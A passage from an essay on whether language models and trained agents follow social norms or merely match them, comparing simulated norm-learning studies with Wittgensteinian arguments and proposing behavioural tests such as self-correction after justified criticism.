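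### Whether the two studies disagree

The debate newcomers copied habits along with the norm, apparently without distinguishing between them. Li and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as always leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight, and according to the main text of *NormGym*, it never identified the habit as the norm.

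The paper's appendix complicates this result, because performance fell on the two norms that forbade a particular door. In one case, the model took the other agents' habitual pauses as a sign that people were queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. It inferred a false norm from the habit, though it didn't state the habit itself as the norm. The model had already solved all eight norms perfectly, so they were probably among the easiest for it. A habit seems more likely to mislead a newcomer that is still unsure of the norm.

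The two studies also measure copying differently. In the debate, a newcomer that adds a needless star has copied a habit, even if it also follows the norm, whereas in the café, a newcomer that pauses after every move still succeeds if it reaches the counter and leaves without a violation. A newcomer could therefore get a perfect score in the café while copying habits. The café test does measure whether the model states a habit as a rule, and on this the gap between the studies is smaller than it looks. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent were spurious, meaning that they were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required route to the exit and some areas to keep out of, much like the debate rule that required a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish".

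Differences between the models probably matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest available when Li's team tested it. In the debate, the second models were much smaller, and the newcomer they were helping was smaller still. The one strong model that Wynn's team mention, Claude Sonnet, had only a memory and no hint that there was a norm to find. In the café, a model about the size of Qwen3 8B almost never succeeded, so testing whether it could ignore a distracting habit would have had little point.

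Sanctions were also much easier to interpret in the café than in the debate. The café instructions told the newcomer that a red cross meant a violation and that its goal was to infer the norm. The cross appeared immediately on the agent responsible, so the newcomer could watch one agent get a cross for leaving by the left-hand door and another leave by the right-hand door without one. In the debate, the established agents always obeyed the norm, so the newcomer could learn only from its own refusals, and "No response." looks the same whatever was wrong with the message.

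Real groups usually fall somewhere between the two. People frown at a particular person at a particular moment, which is more informative than silence, but they don't explain what the frown means. A model that did well with red crosses might do much worse in an office where colleagues stop answering its messages.

The two studies are compatible. Smaller models with little feedback copied whatever the group did. The evidence that a stronger model can set a habit aside comes from one model, eight easy norms and unusually clear penalties. Neither study tested what a strong model does when copying a habit would hurt its performance and it hasn't yet worked out the norm. Li's team could test this by putting GPT-5.6 Sol back in the café with a norm it has only half learned, among agents who all take a pointless detour. The model would have too few turns to take the detour and still reach the door.

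## Whether trained systems follow norms or only match them

In the simulated café, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes worked out where it was forbidden to walk and then took a longer route every time. In doing so it matched the norm. Some readers of Wittgenstein think that no trained system can do more than this, whatever tests it passes. Their argument has three premises:

1. Following a rule requires taking part in a practice.
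2. Taking part in a practice requires sharing a form of life with the other participants, or being answerable to them.
3. Trained systems don't share a form of life with anybody and aren't answerable to anybody.

If all three are true, trained systems only ever match rules.

### A conversation in which one side keeps score

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) defends a current version of this argument for language models. He borrows Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. Fenoglio says that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score. She decides whether an answer is correct, and people are responsible for what happens if somebody acts on it. An answer has no standing if nobody reads it, and if she rejects it, it counts only as a rejected move.

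According to Fenoglio, a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle hasn't made a mistake, even though its answer is wrong, because it never committed itself to the date. A more capable model wouldn't commit itself to its answers either, but people would forget this more easily because the answers would be more persuasive.

### What participants have to share

*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) states the usual form of the first premise: following a rule means taking part in a practice that accepts some applications and rejects others, not just consulting an inner formula. This is plausible for the norms of queuing, which exist only because people maintain them. It is more doubtful for rules in general, since Baker and Hacker require only that other people could learn the practice, and Pettit admits that a solitary rule-follower is conceivable.

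Fenoglio supports the premise with Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system determines how it should go on. But Kripke's sceptic makes the same claim about an isolated person, and a chatbot with millions of users isn't isolated. Kripke's solution is also more permissive than Fenoglio's. If people may say that a speaker means addition by "plus" because her answers mostly agree with theirs, they could say the same of a model, unless they had a further reason to exclude machines.

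The further reason might be that machines don't share our form of life. Fenoglio quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him, and thinks it applies even more strongly to language models. A model has never stood in a queue or worried that the cheese would run out. But the remark is about whether we could understand the lion, who might still follow rules that other lions understood.

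It is also unclear how much of a form of life the participants need to share. If a form of life includes everything that comes with having a human body and a childhood, models don't share ours, but it is hard to see why keeping to the right-hand door should require so much. If it means agreeing in most judgements about particular cases, models share much of ours. They estimate Americans' opinions of everyday behaviour closely, though they make unexpected errors about some behaviours, such as mumbling at the movies. On this second reading, models share our form of life to some degree, but the argument works only if they don't share it at all.

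### Whether being held to account makes the difference

Fenoglio relies more on the other half of the second premise. On his account, undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction a participant, and she bears the consequences if they stop accepting her word. He calls this criterion positional and says no behaviour could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

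This criterion seems right for responsibility but wrong for following a rule. Suppose the regulars at a Havana shop decide that an elderly tourist will never understand their queue. They stop correcting him and let him be served whenever he reaches the counter. He still asks who is last, waits his turn, and sits back down when he notices he got up too early. He is following the norm even though nobody holds him to account.

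The criterion also gives an odd result in the other direction. A government might one day register AI agents, require each to put down a deposit, and let customers claim against it. If that were enough for the position Fenoglio describes, an agent could start following rules when it was registered, with no change in what it did or how it worked. Legal responsibility can begin this way, but a learner driver who stops at red lights is already following the rule before she gets her licence.

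Fenoglio could reply that the tourist learned to follow rules among people who did hold him to account. That is probably true, but it changes the criterion from the position someone occupies now to the way he learned. Language models also learn partly from people's assessments when developers train them on ratings. Fenoglio says that this only constrains what a model produces, and that there is no place inside it for reasons. But that is a claim about how the model works, so it needs evidence about models, which the positional criterion can't provide.

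The tourist still differs from a door that closes by itself, because he treats getting up early as a mistake. This is answerability, and it doesn't depend on anyone punishing him. It is better to ask whether a trained system has anything like answerability than whether it occupies the right position, though the first question is harder to answer.

### Counting a system by its role in the language game

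Some theories of meaning require less. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) applies two of them to chatbots. The first comes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who worried about a regress. If a child could learn the rules of a language only by understanding statements of them, she would already need a language to understand those statements. Sellars called his solution pattern-governed behaviour. Speakers who know the rules reinforce some of the child's responses and not others, until she moves from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet" as they do. The rules explain her behaviour because they guided her teachers, even though she doesn't yet have them in mind.

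Training a language model resembles this, except that an algorithm does the reinforcing. Janović and Babič think we hardly need a philosophical argument to see a chatbot's behaviour as pattern-governed. They also point out that a child starts with a small selection of words, and adults connect some of them to things by pointing, whereas a model gets an enormous amount of text that nobody has arranged for a learner.

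The second theory is Paul Horwich's. On his view, a word gets its meaning from an idealised law about the circumstances in which people accept particular sentences containing it. The law describes what speakers do, not what they ought to do, and actual speakers deviate from it much as real gases deviate from the ideal gas laws. Someone whose use of a word is governed by this law follows a rule implicitly, even if she could never state the rule. Janović and Babič contrast this with merely apparent rule-following, where a thing behaves as if it followed a rule, as the Earth does when it orbits the Sun.

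Janović and Babič say that a chatbot seems at first to pass Horwich's test, because it uses most words much as the community does. Horwich later considered also requiring that a rule-follower sometimes correct herself by acting against her first inclination, though he wasn't sure this was necessary. Janović and Babič think chatbots do badly on this further condition, because a chatbot revises an answer only when somebody prompts it to and has no senses or limbs with which to check its words against the world.

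This is a fair description of a text-only chatbot, but the café newcomers saw a picture on each turn, chose where to move, and often rewrote their guess at the norm after a red cross. Use theorists could therefore count some current systems as implicit rule-followers more confidently than Janović and Babič do. But Horwich still has to explain which departures from the law are mistakes, as Warren had to for his normal situations. A system's role in the language game helps explain how its words can be meaningful to the people who use them, but it is less helpful in explaining how the system itself could be guided by a norm.

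### Responding to a norm and owning it

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes being responsive to norms from owning them, a distinction missing from the argument. A system is responsive to norms if it tracks them and adjusts when it breaks one. It owns norms if it recognises them as binding on it, treats what it says as its own commitment, and can answer for it. Leighton thinks language models are responsive to norms but don't own them.

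In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user says she meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and tells her about the town's replica tower with a cowboy hat. Leighton considers this real participation in a linguistic practice, because the model responded to the correction and they ended up talking about the same place.

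In another example, a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and accepts the user's correction. In a new conversation, it might say Sydney again. Leighton concludes that the model never really revised anything, and that the correction only changed the text it was using to predict its next words.

Forgetting a correction is weaker evidence against following a norm than it seems. A woman with severe amnesia might realise that she has taken somebody's place in a queue, apologise and move back, then do the same thing the next morning. While she remembered the correction, she treated it as relevant to whether she was right. She could have been following the norm then, even though she later forgot the correction.

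Leighton doesn't think adding a memory to a model would be enough, because retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as owning it. The model would also have to recognise its earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain what it did later, and respond to any contradiction by defending, revising or retracting what it had said. According to Leighton, current systems can argue for an action in one conversation and against it in the next without any pressure to reconcile the two.

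A developer could test much of this, so Leighton's position is more open to evidence than Fenoglio's. But Leighton isn't entirely consistent about it, calling the gap a conceptual distinction that better training won't overcome while also saying the analysis is only about current architectures. These claims are compatible if the difference between responding and owning is conceptual, and which of them a particular system does is an empirical question. Leighton also requires self-awareness, which behavioural tests may be unable to establish.

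Following a rule seems to require more than responsiveness but less than full ownership. The tourist whom everyone has given up correcting can follow a rule without answering to anyone in the shop, but he has to treat some of his own actions as wrong. A system that adjusts its output after a complaint might not be doing even that.

### Whether reward can supply a practice

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) argues that pairs of artificial agents that invent signals to solve a task together can have a practice of their own. On its account, each agent's partner provides the "others" that Wittgenstein's argument requires, and the reward provides a criterion of correctness because miscommunication lowers it. The agents' form of life is their shared architecture, learning history and goal.

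Fenoglio says that an exchange between machines has no communicative standing until a person takes it up, so he denies that the groups of models that settled on a shared letter had a norm. He seems right that they had none, but for a simpler reason, which is that no agent treated another's unusual letter as wrong. That reason would no longer apply if the agents started to object to unusual letters, though Fenoglio's still would.

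One reason reward is a poor substitute for a practice is that two agents can earn it without using a signal in the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes a game in which the agents act in separate environments and share only the signal and the reward. It measures how similarly the agents interpret signals as well as how often they succeed, because success doesn't guarantee agreement. For example, one agent might send a signal when it sees a storm, and the other might respond as if the signal meant a wolf. If hiding is the right action in both environments, both get the reward.

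Second, the agents can't treat the reward as mistaken. When a man in Havana shouts at a woman who is only returning to her place, the rest of the queue can tell him he is wrong. In the game, whatever the designers reward is correct by definition, so the agents can't make the distinction Brandom used against Haugeland's account of sanctions.

Some agents trained by reward develop a form of self-correction. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes an example, though the paper is about structures relevant to consciousness, not whether agents follow rules. Two agents each see a private number at the start of a ten-step episode and have to remember it. The reward depends on each agent acting correctly on both numbers, so they need to tell each other what they saw. On each step, an agent can stay silent or send one of six symbols for a small penalty. It also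 receives an echo of its last message, but a quarter of the time the researchers replace the echo with a random symbol. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the message they had tried to send, and to send another message when it did.

Nobody programmed the agent's response to the echo, and a thermometer has nothing like it. But the agent is comparing the echo with the message it meant to send, as a typist might notice a wrong letter on the page. The echo can therefore reveal an error in transmission but not in how the agent uses a symbol. If the agent gradually started using the symbol for 1 to mean 2, every clean echo would still match what it had tried to send. Only its partner's failures could reveal the error, and they would not show which of the two had changed.

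### Training on the factors that align people

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, use Wittgenstein for a more practical purpose. They call a machine aligned if it does what people expect when they give it a command, and they set aside whether machines think or have values. By this definition, a machine that only matched people's norms could still be aligned.

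They start by observing that people also interpret commands differently, even in mathematics, and that shared training and group life keep their interpretations roughly aligned. Their model sorts the factors responsible into three layers: culture on the outside, social groups in the middle, and individual psychology at the centre. Members of the same social group usually share a culture, but people who share a culture may belong to very different groups, so someone tends to be better aligned with a colleague than with a compatriot she has never met. On this account, none of these layers influences how machines process symbols.

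One remedy is to make people more like machines, by training them to write precise code or by proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya think this helps but can't solve the problem. Today's autonomous systems are too complex for such proofs, and even skilled programmers with different personalities make different kinds of mistakes.

The other remedy is to change how machines learn. Developers often add exceptions after something goes wrong or list everything they want in advance. If a machine squeezes oranges to fit more of them into a crate, they add a rule against squeezing. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya argue that such lists never end, and that different people would interpret them differently anyway. They recommend three kinds of training instead:

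- In vicarious learning, the machine observes people who understand one another giving and carrying out commands in many contexts, along with information about their psychology, groups and culture.
- In feedback training, the machine carries out commands and a trainer says only whether the result is satisfactory. The machine learns to connect each verdict with the kind of person who gave it.
- With software diversity, developers build separate systems for people with different combinations of these factors, at the risk that someone uses a system meant for somebody else.

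Under the proposal, engineers can partly reproduce shared natural reactions by collecting data on how each person continues an example. This is sensible when a norm varies from place to place. Without such data, a system trained only on shoppers in one country would apply their queueing norms everywhere.

Language models have made some of the description out of date. They have learned many social and cultural patterns from text without anyone labelling the writers' backgrounds, as their estimates of American opinion suggest. The advice that trainers shouldn't explain their verdicts also looks doubtful. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya worry that a machine would misinterpret the explanation, but in Anthropic's experiments, examples in which an AI discussed its reasons improved behaviour much more than examples without them. The experiments count against withholding reasons as a general policy, though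 they don't refute the advice, because the reasons in the examples weren't a trainer's explanations.

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya admit that none of their methods settles what to do in a truly new situation. Suppose chess players have one minute per move, and one of them knocks over some pieces and has to put them back. People can discuss whether that time counts towards her minute and agree on an answer. Until they do, there is no verdict on the case for a trained system's answer to match.

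### Four marks to test for

No experiment could change Fenoglio's mind about present systems, because his criterion isn't about behaviour. For the other positions, it matters what a system does when something goes wrong. Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide who may go to the front of the queue for cheese.

The first mark is whether the model can tell a mistake from a change of rule. Suppose the butcher's friends go straight to the counter for a week. If the other customers grumble and the friends look embarrassed, the friends are breaking the norm. If nobody minds and newcomers start expecting it, the norm has probably changed. A model that kept turning the friends away in the first case but let them through in the second would be distinguishing what the group accepts from what people have recently done. Pettit would recognise this as part of tracking a common pattern. But an anthropologist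 could do the same for a group whose norms she had no intention of following, so success wouldn't show that the model applied the standard to itself.

Correcting oneself after criticism comes closer to answerability, provided that some of the criticism is wrong. A model that apologises to everybody is only giving way, like some of Asch's participants. The researchers could measure how often a model changes its decision after justified criticism and subtract the rate for unjustified criticism. If the rates are 95 and 90 per cent, the difference is only 5 points. A large difference would suggest that the model uses criticism as evidence about what is correct, especially if it also decided similar cases differently afterwards. Horwich's further condition would then be met, and Leighton would see responsiveness. For ownership, Leighton would also want the model to stand by the correction in later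 conversations or explain why it changed its mind. Ginsborg would ask whether the model took its new decision to be appropriate, which the difference in percentages can't establish.

Researchers can also check whether a model applies the reasons it gives to new cases. If it says that a pregnant woman went first because standing was hard for her, it should normally let a man on crutches go first too, and change its decision about the woman if she has a chair. This consistency would show that the stated reason predicts the model's conduct. Such evidence matters most on Brandom's view, which requires speakers to be able to give and ask for reasons. Consistency still wouldn't show that the model was committed to the reason, since a lawyer can argue consistently from principles she doesn't hold. A failure to give reasons would also be hard to interpret. Wittgenstein says that everyone's reasons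 give out eventually, and Ginsborg describes a child counting by twos who knows that 42 comes after 40 but can't say why.

The last mark is objecting when others break the norm. The three-year-olds in the block game objected much more when the puppet had said he would play. A good test would therefore vary whether the norm applies to the person who seems to break it. The model should object when a customer pushes into the queue, but not when somebody walks to the counter to ask the time. It should do this without being told to police the queue or rewarded for each objection. Vinitsky's agents punished what their group punished, but their designers had rewarded them for doing so.

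Haugeland would accept this mark most readily, since censure is central to his account of norms. Brandom would also require the objections to be open to correction. A model could still object to every queue-jumper while ignoring the same fault in its own decisions. The man who pushed into the cheese queue could do that too, but he would at least admit to pushing in if challenged. The researchers could therefore show the model one of its own past decisions that broke the norm, labelled once as its own and once as another system's, and see whether it objects both times.
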